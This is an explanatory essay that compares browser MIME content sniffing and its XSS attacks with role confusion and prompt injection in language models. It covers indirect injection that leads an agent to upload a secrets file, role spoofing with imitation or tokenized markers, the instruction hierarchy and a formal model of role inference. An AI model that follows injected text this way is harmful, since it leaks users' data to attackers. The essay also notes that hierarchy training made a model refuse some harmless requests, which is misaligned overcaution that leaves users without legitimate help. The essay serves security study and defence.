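# Content sniffing and role confusion: when browsers and language models guess what their input is

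## Declared labels, guessed types and why the difference matters for security

Content sniffing means guessing a file's type from its bytes instead of relying on the type the sender declares. Web browsers do it because some servers label their files wrongly. Role confusion is a similar failure in language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model attributes a passage to a different source than the one the surrounding software declares, for instance by treating text from a web page as a request from the user. Either failure can let an attacker who controls only an input's content do things that the input's label doesn't permit.

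A website lets its members upload pictures but not web pages, because a web page can carry a script, a small program that runs in the browser of whoever opens it. One member uploads a file that the site accepts and serves as a picture. When another member opens it, the browser inspects the first bytes, finds something that resembles HTML, the language of web pages, and runs the script inside. Security engineers call this cross-site scripting. WHATWG's *MIME Sniffing*, the standard for how browsers should guess file types, describes a similar attack and warns that the attacker might steal the visitor's login credentials. According to *Content Sniffing with Comma Chameleon* (2016), a Google Research publication, the attacker can read the visitor's data on that site and act there in the visitor's name. *Internet Explorer facilitates Cross Site Scripting* (2007), a web developer's post, described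 the weakness in Microsoft's browser of the time, which ignored the declared type and guessed from the first few hundred bytes.

A user asks an agent, a language model that can also take actions, to summarize a web page. This agent can run commands on the user's computer. It fetches the page, and the software around the model labels the text as outside material. The page contains a hidden instruction to send a file of passwords to a stranger's server, and the model carries it out. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested this situation in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They put a secrets file on the agent's machine and counted an attack as successful when the agent uploaded the file.

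### Labels, guesses and privilege

A declared label is the type or source that the sender or the serving software assigns to an input. On the web, it is the Content-Type header, a line the server sends with a file to name its type in a standard form, such as text/html for a web page or image/jpeg for a photograph. In a chat system, it is the role, the declared source of a passage. The receiving program also classifies the input itself. A browser settles on a type after looking at the bytes. A model treats a passage as having a particular role, called the inferred role, whatever its declared label.

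Each type also carries a privilege, which is what the receiving program allows an input of that type to do. IETF's *Media Type Sniffing* (2011), an expired draft standard for browsers, classes plain text and JPEG images as low-privilege and HTML as high-privilege, since HTML can run scripts. A browser that reads a GIF image as HTML has, in the draft's terms, created a privilege escalation vulnerability in the server. Wrong guesses are dangerous when they raise an input's privilege, and many don't. If a browser mistakes one image format for another, for example, the file can do nothing new.

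The protection a label gives also depends on who writes it. A malicious server can declare any type it likes, as the draft points out, so the Content-Type header offers no protection against the server. The header protects people when an honest server labels content supplied by a dishonest stranger, as can happen on upload sites. Agents are in the same position, because the provider's software assigns the role but anyone who can publish a page or send an email can supply the words.

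In both cases, one component checks or labels the input as one type, and another component treats it as a different type. The website's upload filter accepts the file as a picture, and the browser runs it as a page. Both programs may be following their own rules correctly. The IETF draft attributes the problem to browsers using a different sniffing algorithm from the one servers expect. With the assistant, the serving software labels the page as outside material, but the model acts on one sentence in it as though the user had typed it. The comparison is less exact here, because the serving software may only label the page without examining it, and because developers rely on the model to enforce the same label that it misreads.

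Programmers know a related fault as type confusion. *CWE-843*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines it as setting up a resource such as a variable as one type and later accessing it as another, incompatible type. In one of its examples, a short C program stores either a name or an ID number in the same memory location and uses a separate flag to record which one is there. The program stores the memory address of the text "Hello World", sets the flag to "name", then writes a number into the same location without changing the flag. When it prints, it checks the flag, treats the number as an address and prints "ello World", because the number happens to be the address of the second letter. An attacker who could choose the number could point the program at arbitrary memory, which can lead to a crash, a leak or the running of hostile code. As with the picture and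 the web page, the same bits can be read in two ways, and the harm comes from the difference between the two readings. The C program differs in that it relies on an outdated label, while the browser and the assistant override a correct label with a guess.

### What a language model receives

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text that are often a word or part of a word, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer turns text into a sequence of tokens, and the model repeatedly predicts the next one. This single sequence contains everything the model has to work with in a conversation, including the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own earlier answers and the web page it has just fetched. In *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (2026), an essay to accompany their paper, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell contrast models,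 which have a single channel, with people, who can tell their own thoughts from someone else's speech because the two arrive through different channels.

Software therefore labels the parts. Five roles cover most current systems:

- System: the application developer's standing instructions, constraints and list of available tools.
- User: the messages of the person using the application.
- Assistant: the model's earlier answers.
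- Reasoning: the working that many recent models write out before they answer.
- Tool output: text that reaches the model from outside, such as a web page, a file, an email or the result of a calculation. It should inform the model but not command it.

These labels developed piecemeal. According to Ye and colleagues, a user who sent GPT-3 a bare question in 2020 might get another question back, because the model simply continued the text. People learned to format their prompts like a script, with a speaker's name before each line. In 2022, ChatGPT turned those names into markup that software added and users could no longer edit. The tool role first returned the results of simple function calls, then became the channel for all outside information. Ye and colleagues describe roles as an attempted "type system for language," in which moving a sentence from the user role to the tool role should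 change it from a command into data.

A chat template is the set of rules for turning a structured conversation into one stream of tokens. It inserts role markers, the token or tokens that show where a message starts and which role it has. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that in many templates a marker consists of a special token that opens the message, followed immediately by an ordinary word such as "user" or "tool".

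That special token is a reserved token, a vocabulary entry meant only for role markers, which ordinary text should never produce. If a web page contains the characters of a marker, the tokenizer should break them into ordinary tokens. But Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that common serving software turns such characters inside a tool result into the real reserved token. In their example from Qwen3, a family of openly available models, one twelve-character marker can reach the model either as a single reserved token or as six ordinary tokens. Both versions decode to identical text, so a person reading the logs can't tell which one the model received. The tokenizer runs on the server, so the defender controls which version the model receives.

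A chat model receives text from every source as a single stream of tokens. The boundary between sources exists for the model only as more tokens, and training has to teach the model to respect it. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, argues that models cannot consider where a token came from, because everything has been joined together (Willison, 2025). He compares this to SQL injection, an old attack in which text from a web form ends up running as a database command. His claim is too strong for chat models, which do receive the markers and, as Edelman and colleagues found, make some use of them.

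### Prompt injection and the instruction hierarchy

Prompt injection is text from a low-authority source that a model acts on as an instruction. In a direct injection, an application's user types the text, for example to make a translation service do something other than translate. An indirect injection comes from a third party and reaches the model through a web page, an email or some other tool output.

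Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Until then, they wrote, people had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. They observed that when an application retrieves documents and feeds them to a model, the line between data and instructions blurs, and processing an untrusted document becomes comparable to running untrusted code. The systems they tested included the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read and summarize the page on the screen. Instructions on that page affected the model even when the user could not see them. They listed other routes, including emails, code repositories and images, and warned of stolen data and of injections that spread from one user's email assistant to the next.

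A year later, *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) proposed training models to rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool output. It compared the models of the day to a computer that runs every instruction in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. Under the hierarchy, a model should still follow lower-ranked instructions that are compatible with higher-ranked ones, such as a user's request that a car-sales chatbot answer in Spanish. If the two conflict, the model should ignore the lower-ranked instruction where it can and otherwise refuse. The paper was stricter about web pages and treated every instruction found there as one to ignore.

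To train this behaviour, they had other models write attacks, then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as it would have if it had never seen the injected text. Resistance to attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training, rose by more than 30%, even though the training data contained no jailbreaks. The training also made the model refuse some harmless requests. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) credits this work as the first training-based response to prompt injection and extends the ranking to five levels.

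OpenAI's published rules for its models now contain a version of the same idea. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a Chain of Command that gives each instruction an authority level. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *How to Effectively Use the "developer" Role in OpenAI Responses API?*, quotes the levels from highest to lowest: platform, developer, user, guideline and no authority. Tool messages have no authority, and neither does quoted or untrusted text inside other messages. Role markers can't separate such text from the rest of a message. When a user pastes in an email from a stranger, the whole message has the user role, and the model has to judge from the content which part is the user's request.

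The bottom level of the official ranking also includes the assistant's own messages, but in practice a model relies heavily on what it has already written, so the priorities it follows can differ from the official ones. Ye and colleagues point out that a model produces reasoning in order to act on it, so text that passes for the model's own reasoning may carry more weight than text that passes for the user's.

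Training a model to follow a role hierarchy makes it more important to identify roles correctly, because any text that obtains a privileged role also gains that role's influence. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) therefore treats correct labelling as a security requirement. Role confusion occurs when a model treats text as coming from a role other than its declared one. Role spoofing is an injection that works by making text appear to come from a more trusted role, so it depends on the model following the hierarchy.

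### Two separate questions

Ye and colleagues conclude that models recognise a role mainly by how a passage sounds. Edelman and colleagues found that models use a mixture of content cues (a passage's wording and meaning) and structure cues (the markers and layout around it), and that the mixture varies from model to model. How much a model relies on content to infer roles therefore has to be measured. One way to do this is with a role probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to identify which role the model assigns to each token.

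A model that infers roles from wording isn't necessarily easier to hijack. In ordinary conversation the wording and the declared role nearly always agree, so relying on wording rarely causes a visible mistake. A model may also misjudge who is speaking and still refuse, because the request resembles attacks from its training. Or it may correctly identify a web page as tool output and follow the page's instructions anyway. Showing that the habit makes hijacking easier requires at least one of two findings, and either could hold without the other. One is that attacks succeed more often against models that rely more on wording. The other is that, within a single model, attacks succeed more often when the inferred role is further from the declared one.

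The usual measure of harm is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the injected text asks, but it can mislead on its own. Edelman and colleagues gave several 2026 models malicious office tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment for agents, once as genuine user requests and once as injections in unfiltered tool output. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of the tasks when the user requested them and 29.7% when they were injected. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 65.5% and 43.2%. Sonnet 5 complied about a third less often when the request came from a tool, while the source made almost no difference for Opus 5. Opus 5's lower attack success rate, which makes it look safer, reflects which tasks it was willing to do regardless of where the request came from.

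## How browsers guessed file types, and how the gap was narrowed

Browsers guessed file types because servers sometimes failed to label files correctly. About 1% of HTTP responses, the messages in which a server sends a file to a browser, lacked a Content-Type header, the label that gives the file's type, according to Caballero Bayerri's doctoral thesis, *Grammar and Model Extraction for Security Applications using Dynamic Program Binary Analysis* (2010). Other responses had a placeholder in the header that named no real type, and some named the wrong type. For example, old versions of Apache, a widely used server program, might label a GIF image as plain text, and a browser that obeyed the label would show garbled characters instead of the picture.

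The people who made the pages often couldn't fix this. Notes by a Chromium developer (2009) point out that headers frequently come from the server's configuration. Changing it often takes an administrator's rights, or at least far more technical skill than clicking an upload button. (Chromium is the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser.)

Competition then spread the practice. Caballero Bayerri argues that users preferred browsers that displayed mislabelled pages, so once one company's browser guessed, the others had to follow or risk losing users. Song writes in *WebBlaze*, a set of slides on web security, that if a page works in Internet Explorer and fails in Firefox, that is Firefox's problem. Guessing also hid the mistakes from site owners, whose mislabelled files looked fine in the browser they tested with.

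### From bytes to a type

Internet Explorer did its guessing in a function called FindMimeFromData. According to a description on a W3C mailing list (2003), the function typically received the name of the cached file, the type that the server suggested and up to the first 256 bytes of the content. The process ran roughly as follows:

1. The function checked the suggested type. If it had no record of that type, it returned the type unchanged and stopped. New types kept appearing, and some were hard to tell from older ones. SGML, a document language that shares many tags with HTML, could easily pass for HTML.
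2. Otherwise, the function compared the bytes with a list of signatures, which are patterns that identify a format. Most image formats have a fixed signature at the very start of the file, known as magic bytes. Internet Explorer 7 had signatures for 32 types, and Apple's Safari 3.1 had them for 10.
3. The function returned a single type as its verdict.
4. The browser used that type to choose a component to handle the file. An image went to the image decoder, which can only draw it. HTML went to the page engine, which also runs scripts.

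HTML was hard to identify in the second step because it has no magic bytes. A web page can begin with any of several tags, with a comment or with ordinary text. Internet Explorer 7 therefore searched the bytes it had received for certain HTML tags at any position. But many image formats reserve space for comments and other metadata, so the search could find tags in a real image. *the hazards of mime sniffing* (2007), a blog post, demonstrated this with an image whose comment field contained a script, which Internet Explorer ran. Users had been able to switch the behaviour off since an update to version 6, but in version 7 it was still on by default.

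The image data around the tag did not stop the script from running, because HTML parsers tolerate errors. The browser displays what it can't interpret and continues parsing.

### Two verdicts on the same file

A site that accepts uploads also has to decide what type each file is. According to Caballero Bayerri, it can use the Content-Type header sent with the upload, infer the type from the file's extension, or examine the contents. An attacker controls both the header and the extension, so many sites examined the contents. But Mozilla (2016) describes a web application that checks only the extension and so accepts a file that isn't an image.

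Checking a file's contents helps only if the site and the browser check them in the same way. Suppose, for an invented image format called PIC, that a site's upload filter accepts any file beginning with the letters PIC, but the browser recognises only PIC1 and PIC2. An attacker uploads a file that begins with PIC3 and has an HTML tag a little further on. The filter accepts the file, and the server later sends it out labelled as a PIC image. The browser doesn't recognise PIC3, so it tries its other signatures, finds the tag and treats the file as a web page. The browser's stricter image test does harm here because the browser searches for HTML only in files that fail that test.

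The script then runs with the site's authority because browsers assign every page to an origin, the combination of protocol, host name and port in its address. Under the same-origin policy, a script has full access to data from its own origin and very little to data from any other. A file on the site's server belongs to the site's origin, whoever uploaded it. Besides reading data and acting in the visitor's name, the script can rewrite the site's pages, according to *Content-Types Matter More Than You Think* (2018), a browser engineer's account. Google's *Browser Security Handbook, part 2* reports that site owners had no usable way to confine untrusted content within their own origin.

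### Searching for the mismatches

Adam Barth, Juan Caballero and Dawn Song looked for such mismatches systematically in *Secure Content Sniffing for Web Browsers, or How to Stop Papers from Reviewing Themselves* (2009). They modelled the sniffing algorithms in Internet Explorer 7, Firefox 3, Safari 3.1 and Chrome, and compared the models with websites' upload filters.

The source code of Firefox and Chrome is public. Internet Explorer's sniffing algorithm was secret, and Safari's is in a closed library, although much of the browser is open source. The researchers had to recover the Internet Explorer and Safari algorithms from the compiled programs, and Caballero Bayerri's thesis explains how.

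The thesis treats both the filter and the browser as yes-or-no functions of a file x. F(x) is true if the filter accepts the file as safe. H(x) is true if the browser treats the file as HTML. An attack exists if some file satisfies

F(x) ∧ H(x),

that is, if both are true at once. A constraint solver, a program that finds values meeting a set of conditions, can search for such a file automatically once F and H are available as formulas.

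The analysis obtains H by running the browser's sniffing function on an ordinary file and recording every comparison that depends on the file's contents. Together these comparisons form a condition that any file must meet to take the same route through the code, such as "the first byte is G and the second byte is I". The analysis then reverses one comparison, giving "the first byte is G and the second byte is not I", and uses the solver to find a file that fits. Running the function on the new file reveals another route, and the process repeats. H consists of all the discovered conditions that lead to the verdict HTML, joined by "or".

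Much of a sniffer's work is comparing and searching text. In Safari, 61.6% of the byte-by-byte conditions came from standard text-handling routines, and exploring those routines revealed nothing new about the sniffer. Caballero Bayerri's tool replaced each routine with a single condition, such as "the content contains this tag", and found more of the sniffing code in the same time.

The researchers ran the tool for six hours from each of seven ordinary files of different types. It found 1,558 routes through Safari's algorithm, 12.4% of which ended in HTML, and 948 through Internet Explorer's, 8.6% of which did. The method is better at finding attacks than at ruling them out. Anyone can test a file the solver produces by opening it in the browser, but if the solver finds none, an attack may still exist along a route the tool didn't reach within the time limit.

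They wrote the filter models by hand. One described HotCRP, a system for submitting scientific papers to conferences that accepted only PDF and PostScript files. The other described the Unix file tool, which identifies file types. PHP, a programming language behind many websites, used the tool's signatures, and so did MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia.

The solver found that both formats accepted by HotCRP's filter could carry HTML that Internet Explorer 7 would recognise, but it found no such case for Safari. It found six vulnerable types for each browser when it used the Unix tool's signatures instead. Five of them, including GIF images and MPEG video, were the same for both browsers.

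The researchers confirmed attacks on their own installations of HotCRP and Wikipedia's software. The HotCRP attack explains the paper's subtitle. An author submits a valid PostScript paper that also contains a script. When a reviewer opens the paper in Internet Explorer 7, the script runs as part of HotCRP and can submit a glowing review with a high score in the reviewer's name.

Wikipedia was the harder target because its developers already knew about content sniffing and had built three checks against it. The software compared each upload with the signatures of permitted types, searched the first 1,024 bytes for HTML tags that might trigger a browser's sniffer, and then looked for script code. All three checks had gaps. For example, the test for GIF images was looser than Internet Explorer's, as in the PIC example, and the list of forbidden tags contained only 8 of the 33 it needed.

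Wikipedia's developers left the 25 tags off their list partly because they needed to know exactly what each browser searched for, and Microsoft and Apple hadn't published that. They would also have had to update the list whenever a browser changed, so a more lasting fix had to come from the browsers.

### Two rules for safer guessing

The simplest repair is to stop guessing. Song's slides list this option first and note that it breaks about 1% of HTTP responses. During the standards debate, Barth had invited others to try it by building a browser without content sniffing and using it for a while. Reschke (2008), another participant, replied that Internet Explorer 7 users could already run the experiment by changing a setting. But no browser company wanted to be the first to break those pages, for the same competitive reasons that had led it to start guessing.

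Barth, Caballero and Song instead proposed two rules that let browsers keep guessing. One is that a browser must never guess a type with more privilege than the declared one. It may read a file labeled PNG as a GIF, but it may not read a file with either label as HTML. This protects any site that labels its uploads honestly, however poor its filter.

The researchers also asked for "prefix-disjoint" signatures, meaning that no other type's signature may share an opening sequence of bytes with HTML's. The browser therefore has to look for HTML only at the start of the file, not in the middle. A file that opens with an image's magic bytes then can't also match HTML, whatever its comment field contains.

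The rule about signatures matters most when the server declares no type, because there is then no declared type to limit the privilege of the browser's guess. For example, a site might check that every upload begins like an image but serve the files without a declared type. A browser that searches the whole buffer may find an HTML tag and run the file as HTML, while one that checks only the opening bytes will treat it as an image.

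Disjoint signatures alone wouldn't have been enough. The Unix file tool recognised one audio format by letters several bytes into the file and accepted files that began with an HTML tag. The browser's HTML signature also matches such a file, but the privilege rule still protects the site if the server labels the file as audio. The two rules require a browser to rank types by privilege and to know their signatures in advance. This is harder for a language model that has to sort passages by role.

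The researchers also had to show that a stricter browser would still display existing websites. WHATWG, which based its standard on their work, says the algorithm draws on the sniffers in existing browsers, an extensive database of web content, and measurements from browsers in wide use. The measurements came from Chrome users who had agreed to share statistics and showed how often each signature matched a file.

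These counts settled some disputes about which signatures to keep. A Firefox developer wanted browsers to keep recognising pages by their body tag. Barth answered that, among files with no usable Content-Type, this tag occurred 6,899 times less often than the script tag. The standard includes the body tag anyway. A signature's frequency on ordinary pages measures what users lose when a browser drops it, but doesn't predict what an attacker will send.

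### Which browsers changed

According to Song's slides, Chrome adopted both rules in full and shipped them to millions of users. Internet Explorer 8 adopted part of the privilege rule by no longer treating files labelled as images as HTML. This was enough to block the attack in the picture example, but it left other low-privilege types exposed. The group writing HTML 5, the new version of the web's page format, also adopted both rules.

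Barth made the changes to Firefox himself. His bug report, *Harmonize content sniffing in HTML 5 and Firefox*, compares the browsers' signatures side by side. Firefox 3 checked four characters to recognise a GIF, Internet Explorer 7 checked five, and Chrome checked six, the number specified in the HTML 5 draft. Safari 3.1 had no signature for GIF. Barth's patch brought Firefox's tests for GIF, PNG and PostScript into line with the draft and changed how much of a file Firefox examined. He expected the change in length to make almost no difference outside an attack. He kept the signature for icons, although it almost never matched anything, because removing it might break a page.

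Agreement between browsers in itself improves security, because a site can only filter against an algorithm it knows. In *Content-Type Processing Model*, an early draft of the sniffing standard, Barth and Hickson (2009) therefore advised browser makers to avoid sniffing whenever possible and to follow the published algorithm exactly if they did sniff. The draft later became the IETF document on media types, and WHATWG now maintains its successor.

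Michal Zalewski, a browser security researcher, wrote to a web standards list that nearly every attempt by browsers to second-guess these headers, even with well-defined algorithms, had created security problems that were hard to fix. He also pointed out that a plain text file may legitimately match a signature for HTML. For instance, a web design tutorial might open with sample code. A browser that follows the privilege rule will leave the tutorial as text, but the rule does less to address Zalewski's wider complaint that every new guess gives web developers one more thing to defend against.

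### Nosniff and separate domains

Microsoft introduced a second header, X-Content-Type-Options, in Internet Explorer 8. A server sends it with the value "nosniff" to make the browser keep the declared type. Other browsers, which already sniffed less aggressively, later adopted the header, according to the reference page *X-Content-Type-Options*. Chromium's developers also began counting the pages that the browser would have sniffed without the header. Hemsley (2012) asked for the header to be added to the sniffing standard, but noted that it shouldn't apply everywhere and that the editors would have to work out where it fitted.

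The nosniff header now has two effects. When a page requests a script or stylesheet and the server returns a file with an unsuitable type, the browser blocks the file. When a user opens a file directly, the browser handles it as the declared type. Firefox has applied nosniff to files opened directly since version 72, provided that the server declares a type. A site that turns on nosniff therefore has to label its files correctly, because a mislabeled web page may download instead of opening.

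Adoption of the header has grown but is far from complete. In *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, Helme (2026) counted it on 44,315 of the million most popular sites in August 2015 and on 311,659 in June 2026. These counts don't show how many of the sites without the header are at risk, since many accept no uploads and current browsers won't turn a correctly labelled image into HTML. They also don't show whether the sites that send the header declare the right types.

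Large sites often also serve uploads from a separate domain, which has its own origin. This defence doesn't depend on the browser guessing correctly. Google, for example, keeps user files on googleusercontent.com. If a browser mistakes one of those files for a web page, any script in it still runs, but in an origin with no login cookies or account pages, so the attacker gains little.

Serving users' files from a separate domain creates two problems. The browser doesn't send the main site's login cookie to that domain, so the site needs another way to control access to private files, such as temporary addresses that nobody could guess. And if all users' files share one origin, a script in one file may be able to reach another user's files. Some sites avoid this by giving each user or file a separate host name.

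### The current standard

WHATWG's standard combines the two rules with nosniff. The browser reads up to 1,445 bytes, or the whole file if it is shorter. When the browser reads all 1,445, the result is the same every time for most files. On a slow connection, it may have to decide with fewer bytes, so the same file could occasionally be identified as a different type.

To compare those bytes with a signature, the browser uses a pattern and a mask of equal length. For each byte of the file, it keeps only the bits that are also 1 in the corresponding mask byte, then checks whether the result equals the corresponding pattern byte. A mask byte of FF, in hexadecimal notation, keeps every bit, so the file's byte must match exactly. A mask byte of 00 ignores the file's byte, which is useful when a format stores a length in the middle of its signature. A mask byte of DF removes the bit that distinguishes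 small letters from capitals. It changes a small h (68) to a capital H (48), for example, so one pattern can match a tag regardless of capitalization.

The standard has 17 patterns for HTML. The browser skips any blank space at the start of the file, then checks for an opening angle bracket, the rest of the pattern, and a space or closing bracket. XML, a general format for structured documents, is the only other type whose signature begins with an angle bracket, and it can also run scripts. No image, audio or video signature can match the same opening, as the rule about signatures requires.

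What the browser does with these patterns depends on the declared type:

| Declared type | What the browser does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| HTML or XML | Keeps the label without looking at the bytes | The declared type |
| None, or a placeholder | Tries the full list of signatures | Any type on the list, including HTML |
| None, or a placeholder, with nosniff | Tries the list without HTML, XML and PDF | A type that can't run scripts |
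| Any other type, with nosniff | Keeps the label | The declared type |
| Plain text, in one of four spellings typical of an old Apache bug | Checks for bytes that don't occur in text | Plain text or unidentified binary data |
| A supported image type | Tries the image signatures | An image type |
| A supported audio or video type | Tries the audio and video signatures | An audio or video type |
| Anything else | Keeps the label | The declared type |

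A browser's guess can give a file the power to run scripts in only one row, where the server has declared no usable type and hasn't sent nosniff. The other exceptions are now narrow, as the row for plain text shows. Old Apache installations sent particular text labels with files they didn't recognise, so under the standard browsers apply this check only to text with those exact labels. The standard also includes a warning to browser makers that the check must never produce a type that can run scripts.

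How the browser determines a file's type also depends on why it requested the file. When a page loads an image to display, the browser checks only for image signatures, so an HTML tag in the comment field has no effect. For scripts and stylesheets, the standard requires the browser to keep the type the server declared. The full procedure in the table applies when someone opens the file as its own page, so an attacker has to get the victim to follow a link to the upload.

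### What remains

Missing labels still cause trouble. In a report on Mozilla's bug tracker, the user hanno described a site that permits a list of apparently harmless file extensions. If the server has no type configured for one of them, it sends the file without a Content-Type header. Firefox then guessed HTML even when the site had sent nosniff, a guess the current standard forbids.

Without nosniff, the standard allows browsers to treat such files as HTML, but not all of them do. A 2024 report to Mozilla included two such files, and a tester confirmed that Firefox treated both as HTML while Chrome and Safari treated both as plain text. In an earlier case, a commenter at Mozilla argued that the standard permitted Firefox's behavior and found it odd that Chrome and Safari didn't do the same. A developer who tests only in Chrome could miss the problem.

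Servers can also guess file types, and nosniff doesn't prevent this. *Don't Sniff the MIME*, a talk, describes an old Apache module that chooses the Content-Type header by looking at the first bytes of a response. Its example is the automatic system by which websites obtain security certificates, where some servers repeat part of the requested address in their replies. If an attacker puts a tag in the address, the module labels the reply as HTML, and the browser follows the label and runs the attacker's script. Nosniff makes a browser use the declared label, so it protects a site only if something more reliable than a guess produced that label.

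A file can be dangerous even when it is labeled correctly and the browser doesn't guess its type. SVG is a picture format built on XML, and the standard counts every XML type as scriptable, along with PDF. A site that accepts SVG files as ordinary pictures therefore has the same problem as a site that accepts HTML. Wikipedia was among the sites that accepted SVG uploads at the time of the 2009 research.

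Chrome's developers later wanted to stop one site's page from pulling in private documents from another site, but they couldn't rely on files' type labels. According to a Chromium design document, these labels are frequently wrong, and blocking files on the label alone would break working pages. Chrome therefore checks the bytes to confirm that a file labelled as a document really is one before withholding it. Because this check can only take access away, a mistake may break a page or leave a document unprotected, but it can't turn a harmless file into a program.

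Some files, which security researchers call polyglots, are valid in two formats at once. Better guessing cannot determine which type such a file "really" is. Polyglots are possible when a format allows extra data before, after or inside the content its parser uses. The browser rules limit the damage by specifying which type browsers should choose, but other programs may interpret the same file by different rules.

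*Content Sniffing with Comma Chameleon* studied this problem with PDF. An attacker can exploit it without uploading a file, by controlling part of a server's reply, such as a search term that the server repeats in a data file. If another component reads the reply as something other than HTML, the attacker may be able to extract a user's data from a different site without running a script there. Browsers and plug-ins have since blocked some of these attacks by checking declared types more strictly.

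Outside the browser, programs have no common procedure to follow. *Tug-of-War* (2017) describes a computer with two PDF readers. The more sophisticated one identifies a file as malicious and opens it in a sandbox, a confined area where it can do little harm. It cannot pass that finding to the operating system, so the other reader may open the same file without protection.

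## Three rules a model could use to work out who is speaking

Browser makers could write down a procedure for identifying files and ask every browser to follow it. A language model instead learns how to identify roles during training, so researchers have to infer its procedure from its answers or internal activations. Edelman and colleagues started by describing three rules that a model could follow, then built a small network that can follow any of them, depending on its settings.

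In their setting, each message consists of a real start marker, a role word (user, tool or model), a colon, the content and a real end marker. Whenever the network replies, it has to determine whether the message before the reply came from the user or from a tool. An attacker can write anything inside a message, including an imitation marker, which is ordinary text that resembles a role marker. The attacker can't produce the reserved tokens of a real marker or move the real boundaries. The three rules are:

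- Judge by content. The network infers the role from the wording of the message and ignores the markers.
- Accept any marker. The network looks back for the latest role word that follows something resembling a start marker, whether real or imitation.
- Accept only real markers. The network looks back for the latest role word that follows a reserved start token.

The last rule is the correct one, and it isn't complicated, because every message opens with a reserved token.

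An attacker can imitate wording, markers or both. Content-only spoofing fills a tool message with words typical of a user. Structure-only spoofing inserts imitation markers that seem to end the tool message and open a user message, but the text after them still reads like tool output. Combined spoofing adds user-like wording after the imitation markers. Edelman and colleagues set out how each rule copes:

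| Rule | Clean input | Content-only spoofing | Structure-only spoofing | Combined spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by content | Correct | Fooled | Correct | Fooled |
| Accept any marker | Correct | Correct | Fooled | Fooled |
| Accept only real markers | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

A model that identifies the speaker by content resists structure-only spoofing only because the attacker hasn't changed the wording. A developer who tests such a model with imitation markers alone might wrongly conclude that it can tell real markers from fake ones. Combined spoofing defeats both faulty rules, so an attacker who uses it doesn't need to know which one a model follows.

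### Turning wording into a score

To judge by content, the network needs a number for how strongly each token suggests one role over the other. Edelman and colleagues use

log(probability of the token in user text / probability of the token in tool text).

A positive score suggests that the user is speaking, and a negative score suggests a tool. A token that is equally common in both kinds of text scores zero. The table applies the formula, with natural logarithms, to an invented vocabulary of four words with invented probabilities. One of the words is "null", which programs print when a value is missing.

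| Word | Probability in user text | Probability in tool text | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| please | 0.40 | 0.02 | 20 | +3.00 |
| my | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | +1.10 |
| the | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.58 | −0.54 |
| null | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.05 | −3.00 |

A message containing "please", "my" and "the" has an average score of about +1.19, so the network classifies it as user text. A message containing "null" once and "the" twice averages about −1.36, so the network classifies it as tool text. A single word can mislead, since a tool will occasionally print "please". Over many words, the average becomes positive for user text and negative for tool text, because in this vocabulary words drawn from user text average +1.32 and words drawn from tool text average −1.29.

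The score depends only on which words appear. If a web page's author writes "please" and "my", the passage scores +2.05, as it would if the user had typed it. Likewise, in the construction, the word "user" inside a tool message starts with the same features as "user" in a real header, so the network has to check what comes just before the word to tell them apart.

### What two layers can compute

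The network is a transformer, the design behind current language models, with only two layers. Each layer uses attention, an operation that lets a token collect information from itself and earlier tokens. Attention gives each of those tokens a weight and takes a weighted average of what they hold. The construction works as follows:

1. In the first layer, each token looks mainly at the token just before it, and at others nearby if the settings allow. It stores three averages: the content score, the presence of a real start marker and the presence of an imitation one. The start marker that opens the model's reply thereby stores a summary of the wording just before it. A role word stores which kind of start marker it follows.
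2. The second layer chooses where to read. Some settings direct it to the latest real start marker, where it finds the summary of the wording. Others direct it to the latest role word that follows a start marker. One of these settings, written η, determines how much an imitation marker counts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a real one).
3. The network combines what it has read into a single score, (1 − w) × content + w × role. The role value is +1 for a user and −1 for a tool. The weight w runs from 0, where only wording counts, to 1, where only the role word counts. A positive result means "user".

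The two marker rules use a mechanism that researchers had already described in language models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, these heads predict B. In Edelman and colleagues' account, one layer copies information from the preceding token, and the next layer uses that information to find what to retrieve. Finding the role word after a start marker takes the same two steps.

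The first theorem covers the two marker rules. It sets w to 1 and requires attention sharp enough for the longest conversation allowed. If η is 0, the network identifies the true role throughout every reply, whatever the attacker has written. Changing only η to 1 makes the network return the latest role that follows either kind of marker, which the attacker may have supplied. The guarantee is deterministic and covers every conversation up to the maximum length.

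The second theorem covers judging by content, where chance does matter. Under this theorem, the network will very probably choose the role whose typical wording fills the passage, provided that the signal from those words exceeds the combined effect of three sources of error: other words that attract some attention, imprecise reading in the second layer, and an unlucky draw of words. The theorem applies equally to honest and spoofed messages because it concerns the role that the wording suggests, so the features that make the rule accurate on clean text also make it easy to fool.

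The theorem also gives a bound on the error. If the first two sources use up no more than half the signal, the chance of a wrong answer is at most

exp(−nμ² / 8M²),

where n is the effective number of words the network attends to, μ is the average strength of a word's signal and M is the largest score, in either direction, that any word can have. For tool text in the invented vocabulary, μ is 1.29 and M is 3, so the bound falls to 5% at about 130 words. Far fewer would normally be enough, because the bound makes no assumption about how the scores are spread. A longer message doesn't necessarily help either, since words outside the range of the network's attention add nothing.

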